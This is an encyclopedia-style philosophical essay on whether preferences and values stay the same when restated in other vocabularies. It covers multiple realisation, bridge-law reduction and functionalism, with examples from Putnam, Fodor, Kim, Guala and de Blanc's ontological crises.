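# Do values and preferences survive redescription?

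## What does it mean to restate a value in another vocabulary?

Redescribing a value or preference means stating it, or its object, in another vocabulary, a different set of terms with its own distinctions. A psychologist describing what someone wants draws distinctions that the person's own words don't, and a physiologist draws still others. The problem, which arises in the philosophy of mind, decision theory and, more recently, research on artificial intelligence, is to say when a preference survives restatement and when a different one has replaced it. Some philosophers would add that in some cases there is no fact about which has happened.

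One example shows most of the difficulties. Ruth wants her friend Joan to be happy. She can say this in everyday words, an economist could state it as a ranking of outcomes, and a neuroscientist could try to state it in terms of brain activity. If Ruth had grown up devout, she might have wanted bliss for Joan's immortal soul. If she then stopped believing in souls, she would have had to decide what became of that wish.

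### Preferences, values and utility functions

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y" and describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. For example, Ruth might prefer that Joan enjoy her new job rather than dread it. This preference is an evaluation, so it differs from a belief about the facts. It is subjective because it belongs to Ruth, whereas "Joan's happiness is a good thing" could be true even if no one preferred anything. It is comparative because it ranks Joan's enjoying the job above her dreading it.

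When someone prefers X to Y, most philosophers take X and Y to be propositions, while economists usually take them to be bundles of goods. The encyclopedia points out that the economists' usage is ambiguous. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, so she is really ranking the results she expects from the goods. Even in this ordinary case, it takes some care to say what the preference is for.

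A value is a standing concern that explains many of an agent's preferences. Ruth's caring about Joan explains why she would rather Joan took the job near her sister, and why she would rather break bad news to Joan herself than let her read it in a letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarises the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's view that caring about someone combines several dispositions: acting for their welfare for its own sake, noticing what affects it, feeling good at the prospect of its going well, and feeling fear when it is in danger and relief when the danger passes. Ruth still cares about Joan while asleep or busy with her taxes. Psychologists tend to use "value" more broadly. According to *Psychology and Value*, most of them mean abstract motivational goals that transcend situations, which would make Ruth's concern for one particular friend an instance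 of something more general. In both usages, a value differs from a single preference because it persists across situations and explains many preferences.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. In the simplest version, the only rule is that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Suppose Ruth would rather Joan were happy than content, and content than miserable. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −3. To make the gaps between the numbers meaningful, decision theorists use preferences between gambles. Suppose they assign 1 to Joan's being happy and 0 to her being miserable, and Ruth is indifferent between Joan's being content for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance that Joan is happy and a 30 per cent chance that she is miserable. Joan's being content then gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0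 = 0.7. These numbers summarise Ruth's preferences and need not measure how much pleasure she feels, although economists once understood "utility" as a quantity of pleasure.

### The wanting and the thing wanted

The sentence "Ruth wants Joan to be happy" has two parts that can be restated, the attitude (Ruth's wanting) and its object (Joan's being happy).

Philosophers have restated the attitude of desire in many ways. On the most widely held theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring p about. A rival theory says it is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Timothy Schroeder, drawing on neuroscience, proposes that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive a form of unconscious learning, which he locates in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. These theories differ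 greatly about what desiring is, but all of them leave p unchanged. If p is "Joan is happy", each theory gives a different account of Ruth's attitude, but the attitude has the same object in all of them.

Redescribing the object instead keeps the word "wants" and replaces "Joan is happy". This is easy to confuse with redescribing the wanting when the new vocabulary is that of neuroscience, because both Ruth's wanting and Joan's happiness may turn out to be patterns of brain activity, the first in Ruth's brain and the second in Joan's. If a discovery about Ruth's dopamine showed what her wanting consists in, it would not follow that she wants anything to do with dopamine, whether her own or Joan's.

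Three terms describe how a higher-level description, in words like "wants" or "happy", may stand to a lower-level one.

*Multiple realisation* occurs when different kinds of lower-level mechanism produce the same higher-level kind. The state or mechanism at work in a given case is the realiser. Philosophers usually illustrate this with pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes how pain might go with one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. If Joan has another friend whose brain does the same job through a different mechanism, the two friends may still share a desire, perhaps because the two states have the same functional role, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects.

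*Reduction* means using a more basic theory to derive or explain another theory's claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* includes the stock example of reducing heat to the kinetic energy of molecules. On one classic model, the derivation needs bridge laws, statements that link a term of the reduced theory to a term of the reducing one, such as "temperature" to "mean molecular kinetic energy". Reducing talk of Ruth's wants to talk of her neurons would need a comparable link for "wants".

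*Supervenience* is a weaker relation, in which nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower level. If Ruth's wants supervene on the state of her brain, she cannot stop wanting Joan's happiness unless something in her brain changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* introduces the idea with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. Only one of the two canvases is by El Greco, so a painting's authorship does not supervene on the arrangement of its pigment. A claim of supervenience does not provide a translation from one level to the other, and it may not even explain why the levels change together. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts an early worry among philosophers that supervenience merely indicates that one thing determines another and is not itself the determining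 relation. So a person can accept that Joan's happiness supervenes on her brain and still doubt that any sentence about neurons restates what Ruth wants.

### Four redescriptions of Joan's happiness

The mildest change is **a different name for the same person**. Suppose Joan writes detective novels as J. M. Carrow. Then "Carrow is happy" and "Joan is happy" report the same state of affairs. If Ruth has read the novels without knowing that Joan wrote them, she will say that she wants Joan to be happy and has no feelings about Carrow. Logicians who study preference usually assume that logically equivalent expressions can replace each other. That assumption covers "Joan is happy" and "it is false that Joan is not happy", but not "Joan is happy" and "Carrow is happy", because Ruth could not discover by logic alone that Carrow is Joan.

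**A finer description** keeps to the same sort of subject matter but draws more distinctions within it. An hourly record of Joan's moods over a year might show even contentment, or it might show long stretches of elation broken by several black weeks. Either could pass for a happy year, and when Ruth said that she wanted Joan to be happy, she did not say which she had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Nora, who desires tea. She might want to possess a cup or to drink one, and to do so soon or merely someday. The entry holds that there is a fact about which of these four outcomes would satisfy her. Even then, she may protest that she has not got what she wanted if the tea is stale, laced with arsenic, or brought by a robber. It is harder to say whether there is a fact about which hourly pattern of moods would satisfy Ruth's wish.

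The entries in the hourly record were still moods. **A lower-level description** replaces moods with patterns of neural activity in Joan. Two remarks in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI system could learn what people value, support different conclusions about this description. The first is that its author's values are in principle a function of the low-level state of the world, but the author doesn't care directly about molecules, and people had values before anyone knew of quantum fields. That makes the neural description seem foreign to Ruth's wish. The second is that the author wants other people actually to be happy, not just to look happy, since someone can smile without being happy. If the same is true of Ruth, her wish depends on what is going on inside Joan, and a neuroscientist might one day judge that better than a friend could.

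The most drastic case is **a theory with no exact counterpart** for the thing wanted. An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects, states and distinctions that its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an artificial agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep some region at a set temperature. Its ontology defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If a quantum ontology replaces this one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious how the agent should evaluate any state. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The devout Ruth is in a similar position. She wanted everlasting bliss for Joan's soul, but the view of the world she now accepts has no souls in it. It does contain things that resemble what she wanted, such as Joan's contentment in this life or her peace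 of mind at the end of it. With the neural description, Ruth could at least hope that science would find the pattern that goes with happiness, but if there are no souls, no experiment will find a pattern that goes with a soul's bliss.

Real cases often mix these kinds. A doctor who replaces "happy" with a questionnaire score introduces finer distinctions, and may also introduce a theory of what happiness is.

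### Three possible verdicts

Any restatement allows three verdicts. Ruth's value may be the same as before, in which case the redescription is only a relabelling. Her value may have changed, so that she uses the new words to state a concern she did not have when she used the old ones. Or the question may have no determinate answer, because nothing about Ruth, her past or her words settles whether her present concern is the one she had before.

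A case that puzzles everyone may still have an answer, since ignorance is easy to mistake for indeterminacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some gaps reflect a lack of knowledge or reflection and can be filled in exactly one way. If Ruth thinks for a while about the two records of Joan's year, she may realise that she had always meant the steadier one. Other gaps can be filled in several ways, and the entry calls the outcome "genuinely undetermined". Still others cannot be filled at all, as when someone cannot say whether she prefers the death of two acquaintances or of one friend. The entry is about rankings, but the same caution applies to the identity of values over time.

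A particular preference can also change while the value behind it stays the same. Ruth plans a surprise party for Joan, learns that Joan detests surprises, and drops the plan. Her preference about the party has reversed, but only because her beliefs changed. Her concern for Joan's happiness explains both preferences equally well. Theorists of preference change model this separately from a change in a person's basic evaluations, which would have occurred if Ruth had stopped caring how Joan felt.

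### Promises, wishes and predictions

The choice of verdict has practical consequences. Suppose Ruth promised Joan's dying father that she would look out for Joan's happiness. Years later Ruth has adopted the hourly mood scale, and she says that Joan, who scores well on it, needs nothing more from her. If the scale only relabels what Ruth promised to care about, she may well be keeping her word. If it has replaced that concern with another, she has swapped her promise for an easier one, and Joan's brother could fairly say so. If there is no determinate answer, neither Ruth nor the brother can win the argument by appealing to what she really meant, and they will have to ask something else, such as what the father could reasonably have expected.

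Respecting a person's wishes raises a similar difficulty. Suppose Ruth dies and leaves money to a trustee, to spend on Joan's happiness. A clinic offers a device that would produce the neural pattern found in happy people. Paying for it would honour Ruth's wish only if the neural description restates the wish rather than altering it. Some philosophers understand welfare as the satisfaction of a person's wishes, and many of them count only the wishes she would have after careful deliberation with full information. Applying that test to Ruth would still require a view about which restatements preserve a wish, because much of the information would come in a vocabulary she never used.

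Predicting what Ruth will do also depends on the verdict, though less completely. On the action-based theory of desire, we predict her actions from what she wants and what she believes. If she has learned to talk about neural patterns but still values Joan's happiness, she will treat a brain scan as evidence of it, and will disregard a scan that indicates happiness when Joan is plainly wretched. If she has come to value the pattern itself, the scan will satisfy her. She will behave the same way in either case as long as the scan matches Joan's happiness. Someone who knew how Ruth would act both when they match and when they don't could forecast her conduct without deciding whether her value was "the same", which is one reason the third verdict troubles a forecaster less than it troubles a trustee. Small lapses are poor evidence of a changed value, because a person's readiness to act for someone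 she loves varies with her mood and tiredness, and we do not usually conclude that she has started to care more or less.

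## Can different mechanisms realise the same preference?

Joan's other friend has a brain that works differently from Ruth's. If both friends want Joan to be happy, then wanting it cannot just be the physical state that Ruth's brain is in. This makes Ruth's preference harder to restate in the language of neuroscience than it would be if the same thing happened in the brain of everyone who shared it. Since the late 1960s, most philosophers of mind have assumed that cases like this are common, though a minority doubt it. Philosophers also disagree about whether a preference has to be a mental state at all.

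### Putnam's octopus

The standard argument dates from 1967, when Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, attacked the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. The theory requires mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain to share a single physical-chemical state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. Putnam allowed that this was possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and still have almost identical structures. But the theory was meant to cover every psychological state, so one exception would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly likely that there was one. For example, the theory would be false if a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal were in different physical-chemical states. A defender could declare "the octopus state or the mammal state" to be one physical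 state, but Putnam thought this too ad hoc to take seriously.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a brain state. He modelled an organism as a machine with internal states, sensory inputs and motor outputs. A "machine table" gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of state and input. In a toy table for thirst, an animal in state T that sees water will probably drink and pass into state S, while one that sees no water will probably search and stay in T. The table doesn't specify what T is made of. T is whatever state plays this role, whether in nerve cells or in silicon. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's role makes it the state it is.

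Putnam's evidence for the proposal was modest. We judge whether an animal is hungry or thirsty by its behaviour, and we would not call it thirsty if its behaviour did not seem directed towards drinking. Putnam argued that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar physical details. He wrote mostly about pain, but he suggested that a creature that can feel pain needs something like a "preference function", which gives a very low rank to inputs that signal damage.

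### Dietrich and List on mentalism

Economists also disagree about what preferences are. Behaviourists hold that "Franz prefers coffee to tea" merely redescribes a pattern in Franz's choices, while mentalists hold that it refers to a real psychological state that explains those choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (working paper 2012, journal article 2016), Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing preferences with electrons. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody sees directly, because their best theories need them. The best theories of economic choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so they argue that economists who accept those theories should take both to be real.

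A behaviourist could answer that the theories need only a mathematical ranking, and that nothing forces us to find a mental state behind it. This is where Dietrich and List bring in functionalism. On their account a preference is whatever directs the agent's actions, and a belief is whatever represents the world to the agent. If something in Franz plays the first role, he has a preference. They give the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. We explain this by saying that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen, and if it smells food in the living room instead, we can predict that it will go there. We can do this in complete ignorance of its neurons. (They borrow from Jerry Fodor the further claim that the cat's dependence on its neurons does not make a neural explanation the better one.)

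The comparison with electrons supports the claim that preferences are real, but the claim that they are mental also depends on the functionalist definition. Dietrich and List were cautious about that definition in the 2016 version. They treated playing the role as a sign of a mental state and left open whether mental states also have a felt side that no description of a role would capture.

### Preferences as dispositions

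Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, accepts most of this but rejects the word "mental". He also rejects behaviourism, and gives the example of two diners. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he eats at Bella Napoli too. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. Motives raise a similar problem. Grüne, in *Rational Causes*, describes Hans, who usually visits his grandmother to stay in her will but once went because he was fond of her, a difference that someone watching the visits would not see.

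For Guala, a preference is a disposition. Salt has a disposition to dissolve, which means that it has some causal properties that make it dissolve when someone puts it in water. The water is the trigger, and the "causal basis" is whatever connects the trigger to the result, which we have been calling the realiser. Beliefs are among a preference's triggers, so Guala calls it a belief-dependent disposition, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Saying that Tony prefers Vesuvio roughly means that he will go there if he believes it is open and no more expensive than usual. We can say this without knowing the causal basis, just as people knew that salt was soluble long before they knew about ions. But like all statements about dispositions, it doesn't explain why the trigger produces the result. Saying that opium has a sleep-inducing power, for example, doesn't explain why it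 makes people sleep.

Because this account of preferences leaves their causal basis open, almost any kind of mechanism can realise them. Laboratory mice that have to work for different types of water produce a regular demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Vincent likes the mountains and Margie likes the sea, so their family has a rule of spending half of each holiday in each place. The family therefore treats sea and mountains as complements, although neither Vincent nor Margie does so individually. Guala thinks psychology can explain why a person's preferences take the shape they do, but can explain little about the family's rule or a robot's circuits.

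Functionalists can reply that they never meant "mental" to cover only human psychology, and that a committee or a crab has mental states if something in it plays the right roles. Guala answers that this broader use would be worthwhile only if a single science explained the preferences of people, crabs, robots and committees, which he thinks unlikely. He admits that the disagreement is partly about a word, but it affects what functionalists can say about committees. Putnam had added the condition that nothing that feels pain can divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for feeling pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as one creature in pain. A committee divides into people, so it fails this condition. If functionalists apply the same condition to preference, committees have no preferences. If they drop it, they must explain why a hiring committee has a mind.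 Guala can attribute preferences to the committee without deciding whether it has a mind.

Hausman, whose phrase Guala borrowed, is a mentalist. He holds that preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations, where "total" means that they cover everything that influences a choice except beliefs and constraints. A mentalist account limits preferences to creatures with the mental capacities to have them. In a reply published online in 2023 and in the journal's 2024 volume, Hausman accepted one of Guala's criticisms, conceding that Guala had argued compellingly for attributing preferences to committees, other animals and robots. He now says that his account covers only human preferences, but he still holds that those are mental. In answer to a different critic, who identifies preferences with actual or hypothetical choices, he argued that a disposition to choose something if one believed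 it were on offer is already a mentalist preference. He and Guala therefore differ very little about Tony.

### Three refusals of pepperoni

Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza, and he has since refused it three times. The first time, he remembered the illness and a gut feeling put him off. The second time, he had no gut feeling, but he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. The third time, he refused it out of habit, without thinking. Guala concludes that Tony had one preference throughout, realised by a different mechanism each time.

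Multiple realisation is supposed to be more than variety, and some philosophers have tried to say how much more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* includes Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro among those who question whether it is as widespread as people have assumed. Their test, which they set out in 2016, has four conditions:

- The two cases belong to the same kind in one scheme of classification (here, the theory of choice).
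- They belong to different kinds in another scheme (here, psychology or neuroscience).
- The features that separate them in the second scheme are among the features that make them the same kind in the first.
- The differences in the second scheme are distinct from any differences that the cases already show as members of the shared kind.

For example, a red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition, because colour doesn't help to pull the cork. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings pass it, because each pulls the cork in a different way. Two corkscrews fail the fourth condition if one has a sharper screw and works faster, because the difference in sharpness explains a difference in performance, not two ways of achieving the same performance.

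Tony's refusals fit the first three conditions well. The theory of choice treats them alike, psychologists distinguish emotional reactions from deliberation and habit, and these are what make Tony refuse. The fourth condition is harder to meet. Suppose Tony learns that the illness came from a salad and the pepperoni was harmless. He will probably order the pepperoni on the evening when he deliberates. On the evening when he follows his gut feeling, he may believe the news and still feel his stomach turn. On the evening when he acts from habit, he may order his usual margherita without thinking of the news. The three mechanisms produce the same refusal on an ordinary evening, but they respond differently to a change of belief, and Guala's own account makes response to belief part of what a preference is.

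Whether the mechanism responds to price also matters. Guala says that Vincent's cocaine habit falls outside the theory of choice because it does not vary with the price, though he adds that, strictly, this requires that no price would make a difference. By that standard, if no bribe could get Tony to eat a slice of pepperoni on the third evening, he would no longer have a preference against it, only a habit. If a moderate bribe would work, the habit can count as realising the preference.

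The example therefore succeeds within limits. Tony has one preference with three realisers over the range of evenings that a waiter would care about, but three overlapping dispositions over a wider range. Similarly, Ruth might ring Joan every Sunday at first out of worry, later because she has decided that she ought to, and finally out of habit. If she would go on ringing after learning that the calls upset Joan, we would doubt that the habit still realised her wish for Joan to be happy, even if it still produced the calls.

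### A car buyer and a committee

Guala's other example involves a cycle. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If that person prefers Z to X instead, the preferences are intransitive and form a cycle. In the example, a buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price, and a university committee of three ranks candidates for a job. The table lists the best option first, so Y is the most attractive car on price.

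| Attribute | The buyer's cars | Committee member | The candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

Weighing three attributes against each other is hard, so the buyer compares the cars in pairs and chooses whichever is better on more attributes. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. The buyer therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

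The committee's rules require it to compare candidates in pairs and settle each comparison by majority vote. The first and second members put Smith above Jones, the first and third put Jones above Brown, and the second and third put Brown above Smith. Each result is two votes to one, and together they form the same cycle, with Smith, Jones and Brown in place of X, Y and Z. Every member's own preferences are transitive, so the cycle comes from the voting rule. When the comparisons take place in sequence, the cycle means that whoever enters last wins. If Smith faces Jones first, Smith wins and then loses to Brown. If Jones faces Brown first, Jones wins and then loses to Smith.

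Guala uses the pair to show that only one of the cycles has a psychological explanation. People tend to compare options one attribute at a time, and the buyer does this to save effort. Presenting the cars differently might lead the buyer to weigh all the attributes together and give each car an overall score, and overall scores cannot form a cycle. Guala argues that presenting the candidates differently would not help the committee, because the rule causes its cycle. Someone has to change the rule, and even then the new rule may not produce a winner. If each member gave two points to a first choice and one to a second, every candidate would finish with three.

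Still, the buyer and the committee do not share a preference, because the buyer ranks cars and the committee ranks people. Their preferences share a pattern, which is enough for Guala, who wants to show that the theory of choice applies to agents whose preferences arise in very different ways. But a shared pattern does not show that one particular preference can arise from either mechanism, which is what we would need to know about Ruth and Joan's other friend.

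The example is easy to repair by adding a head of department who, working alone, ranks Smith, Jones and Brown on teaching, research and collegiality, gets the same three rankings as the committee, and uses the buyer's shortcut. The head and the committee then both prefer Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith. Because their preferences have the same content, Polger and Shapiro's test can be applied.

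The repaired case may not meet the third condition. The head of department and the committee both produce the cycle by comparing candidates in pairs and going with two rankings out of three. The head does this in thought, and the committee does it by a show of hands. If the procedure is what matters, this difference is like that between a red corkscrew and a blue one, and the case fails. Guala would presumably reply that the remedies differ. Given a single sheet with all the scores, the head may abandon the pairwise shortcut while the committee votes exactly as before, which is good evidence that the two mechanisms differ in a way that matters.

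But it may also be evidence that the two preferences differ. If a preference is a disposition to choose in certain circumstances, and the sheet is one of those circumstances, then the head and the committee have different dispositions and the case fails the fourth condition. A defender can reply that the sheet changes the head's preference, and so is not evidence about the one the head had before. Similarly, two vases may be equally fragile today even though heating would toughen only one. I find it hard to see how to settle this without deciding how much of the presentation belongs to the option itself, which economists and philosophers also disagree about.

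### Coarse minds and fine brains

The problem with both examples is that the answer depends on how much detail we include. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, think this is true of nearly all the famous cases. They say philosophers describe the mind coarsely and the brain finely, then conclude that one mental state goes with many brain states. "Hunger" covers both the octopus and the human only because it leaves out what each eats and how each finds it. We may find relevantly similar brain activity in the two if we describe their brains just as loosely, whereas describing hunger as precisely as we describe neurons gives us two kinds of hunger to go with the two kinds of brain.

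Bechtel and Mundale support this with the practice of neuroscientists. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the human cortex has 47 areas. He drew on 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and used the same numbers in different species for areas he took to correspond. Brain-imaging researchers now average results over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale argue that little would survive the averaging if each brain did things in its own way. Neuroscientists ignore a good deal of variation to find common areas, much as psychologists do to talk about hunger.

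*Neuroscience and multiple realization* (Aizawa, 2009) disputes that brain mapping undermines multiple realisation. The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* raises a simpler difficulty. We know what it means to describe a psychological capacity more finely, for instance by going from vision to colour vision to vision with three types of colour receptor, but it is much less clear what the matching steps would be for the brain. The argument from brain mapping also covers only living organisms, so it doesn't apply to robots, and it is doubtful at best that it applies to committees.

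It fits Tony's case fairly well. "Prefers not to eat pepperoni" is a coarse description, while "gut feeling", "deliberation" and "habit" are finer ones. We could describe the mechanism coarsely too, as the lasting influence of a bad experience, and then there is only one realiser. Or we could describe the preference finely, by whether the refusal would survive the news about the salad, and then there are three preferences. The same is true of the head of department and the committee. They share one mechanism if we describe it as "two out of three", but they have two dispositions if we count their different responses to the sheet of scores.

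Bechtel and Mundale add that it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying in what respect, and that the right amount of detail depends on why we are comparing them. This weakens the charge against Guala somewhat. A waiter who wants to know what Tony will order can reasonably describe the preference coarsely. So can an economist studying demand across a city, who would gain nothing from knowing which customers acted from habit. A friend who wants Tony to enjoy pepperoni again needs the finer description, because reasoning with him will help on one of the three evenings and probably not on the others.

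### Clarke's dilemma

In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke raises a problem for functionalists that would remain even if everybody agreed on the amount of detail. In his example, Eve assigns a utility of 100 to hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 to a Beyonce song, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyonce on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise is worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85. So Eve ranks Aerosmith for certain first, followed by the 95 gamble, the 85 gamble and Beyonce for certain. According to the functionalist, some physical variables in Eve, of whatever sort, play the roles of these two utilities and this probability and so produce her choices.

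Clarke asks what counts as a variable. "Solid, liquid or gas" is a legitimate one, but "a red solid or a blue liquid, as opposed to a blue solid or a red liquid" seems contrived. If functionalists allow contrived variables, they can group together all of Eve's brain states in situations where the theory gives Aerosmith a utility of 100, however little those states have in common, and call the group "utility 100". Such a group will always exist if Eve chooses as predicted, so the claim about her inner states adds nothing to the claim about how her choices depend on her circumstances, and a behaviourist could accept it. If functionalists rule out contrived variables, for example by requiring each variable to sit in one region of the brain, their claim does go beyond behaviour. But it is then a risky claim about the brain, and functionalism was attractive because it was supposed to avoid such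 claims.

Even a mild restriction, such as requiring that a genuine variable be able to take other values, has odd results. It implies that some possible intervention on a shopper's brain would make her rank 100 apples first, then 2, 3, 0, 1 and 99. Clarke doubts that anyone's choices are that malleable. Functionalists might reply that an intervention "in principle" need not be one that any surgeon could perform, but then it is unclear what evidence would count against them.

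The dilemma is less of a problem for Guala, because he never claimed that a utility had to be an inner variable. He does rely on beliefs, however, and someone could ask the same question about those. On the permissive answer, Joan's other friend and Ruth have the same preference if they would make the same choices in the same circumstances, whatever their brains are like. On the restrictive answer, they might agree in every choice they ever made and still have no such inner state in common.

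## If preferences are reduced to brain states, are they kept, split or abolished?

Reducing Ruth's wish to neuroscience would require linking the word "wants" to something in the brain. If Joan's other friend has the same wish but a different sort of brain, there may be no single brain state to link the word to. Philosophers disagree about whether this means the wish can't be reduced or must be split into different kinds, and a few expect neuroscience to drop the concept of wishes altogether.

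### Bridge laws for a wish

Most of this debate takes for granted the model of reduction by bridge laws from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of cooks, who know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. If we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, the cooks' law follows from chemistry, and nobody concludes that baking soda doesn't exist.

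In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) wrote the model as a schema that also works for preferences. Wx means "x prefers that Joan be happy rather than miserable, and believes a phone call would cheer her up". Rx means "x phones Joan". Nx and Mx describe events in x's nervous system and muscles, respectively.

- Psychological law: Wx → Rx
- Bridge laws: Wx ↔ Nx, and Rx ↔ Mx
- Neural law: Nx → Mx

Anyone who has the preference and the belief is in state N, by the bridge law for W. N brings about M, by the neural law, and M is a case of ringing Joan, by the bridge law for R. So the psychological law follows from the neural one, given the bridge laws. Fodor reads the double arrows as identities between events, so that each event of someone's being in W is an event of their being in N. He does this because, if the arrows meant only that W and N always occur together, W could still be something non-physical.

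If neuroscientists found such an N, Ruth would still have her preference. They would have discovered what it had consisted in all along, and a brain scan would give them a new way to detect it.

### Fodor's wampum

Fodor doubted they would find one. His main example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over dollar bills or strings of wampum, or by signing cheques. A physical description of every monetary exchange would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". It would also have to include kinds of money nobody has invented yet, because a law covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if this list matched a kind that appears in the laws of physics. He expected the same of psychology, largely for Putnam's reasons.

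With several realisers, the link between the preference and the brain becomes:

Wx ↔ N₁x or N₂x or … or Nₙx

Each N on the list may lead, by its own neural law, to some way of ringing Joan, but Fodor denies that joining these laws together produces another law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

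He still held that every psychological event is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. Each episode of Ruth's wanting is some brain event, although no one type of brain event is what wanting is. Psychological laws plainly have exceptions, and this looser scheme allows for them. Suppose a feverish Ruth wants to cheer Joan up one night, believes that a call would do it, and falls asleep with the phone in her hand. The brain event that realised her wish that night was of a kind that doesn't lead to any way of ringing someone. The psychological law fails, but no neural law does. In the original schema, the psychological law could not fail unless a bridge law or a neural law failed too.

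On Fodor's view, then, Ruth keeps her preference because nobody can reduce it. He insisted that this is because of "the way the world is put together", not because neurons are inconvenient to study. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor wavered on this point elsewhere. The difference matters because if we talk about preferences only because our scanners aren't good enough, better scanners would make the talk unnecessary.

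Even the claim that each instance of a preference is some physical state has critics. Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, discusses elasticity, which depends on polymer chains in a rubber band and on an atomic lattice in a metal rod. Elasticity in general can't be identical to both, so many philosophers identify only its instances with physical states. On their view, the band's elasticity is its polymer chains and the rod's is its lattice. Paterson argues that some dispositions are "plurally realised", meaning that a single instance has more than one basis, and that this is as much of a problem for identifying instances as ordinary multiple realisation is for identifying types. He allows that the argument may extend to desires, if desires are dispositions. Tony's aversion to pepperoni looks like a candidate. If it is one standing disposition based on a gut feeling, a memory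 and a habit, it can't be identical to each of them.

### Kim's two minerals

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that mental states have many realisers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If we found that all the millions of green samples supporting "Jade is green" were jadeite, we would no longer think the generalisation well supported, because we would have no evidence about nephrite. Kim concludes that "Jade is green" is really two laws, one about each mineral, and that only the law about jadeite had been tested.

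Kim considers the objection that any kind can be divided in this way, for example emeralds into African and non-African ones. He replies that African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the respects that matter, so observing some tells us about the rest. Jadeite and nephrite lack that resemblance, and so do the realisers of a mental state, if Fodor is right about how varied they are. Kim also argues more directly that scientists group things into kinds by their causal powers, and that a particular instance of pain has the same causal powers as whatever realises it. If the realisers have different powers, the pains do not form one scientific kind.

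Suppose a woman and an octopus both prefer crab to mussels, meaning that each takes the crab when offered both. Psychologists then discover that people's liking for crab fades after several crab dinners in a row. On Kim's view, this gives us no reason to expect the same of the octopus, because the finding holds for people because of how human brains work. Saying that the two have "the same preference" would mean only that one description fits both animals, as "jade" fits both jadeite and nephrite.

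A functionalist could define the preference as one that fades. But then an octopus that never tired of crab would not share the woman's preference, however regularly it chose crab over mussels. Whether the woman and the octopus share a state depends on how finely we describe it, as in Bechtel and Mundale's example of hunger.

The example of temperature suggests that Kim's argument needs a qualification. In a gas, temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of the molecules. An oven with all the air pumped out contains no molecules, but the radiation in it still has a temperature. Heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one in either case, so a difference in realisers does not by itself prevent a generalisation. Kim could answer that temperature is more like emerald than jade, because physicists know what the gas and the radiation have in common, namely how their entropy changes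 as they gain energy. Whether the realisers of a preference also have something relevant in common is partly an empirical question. If human and octopus brains learn from reward in much the same way, for instance, some findings about the woman's taste for crab may also apply to the octopus.

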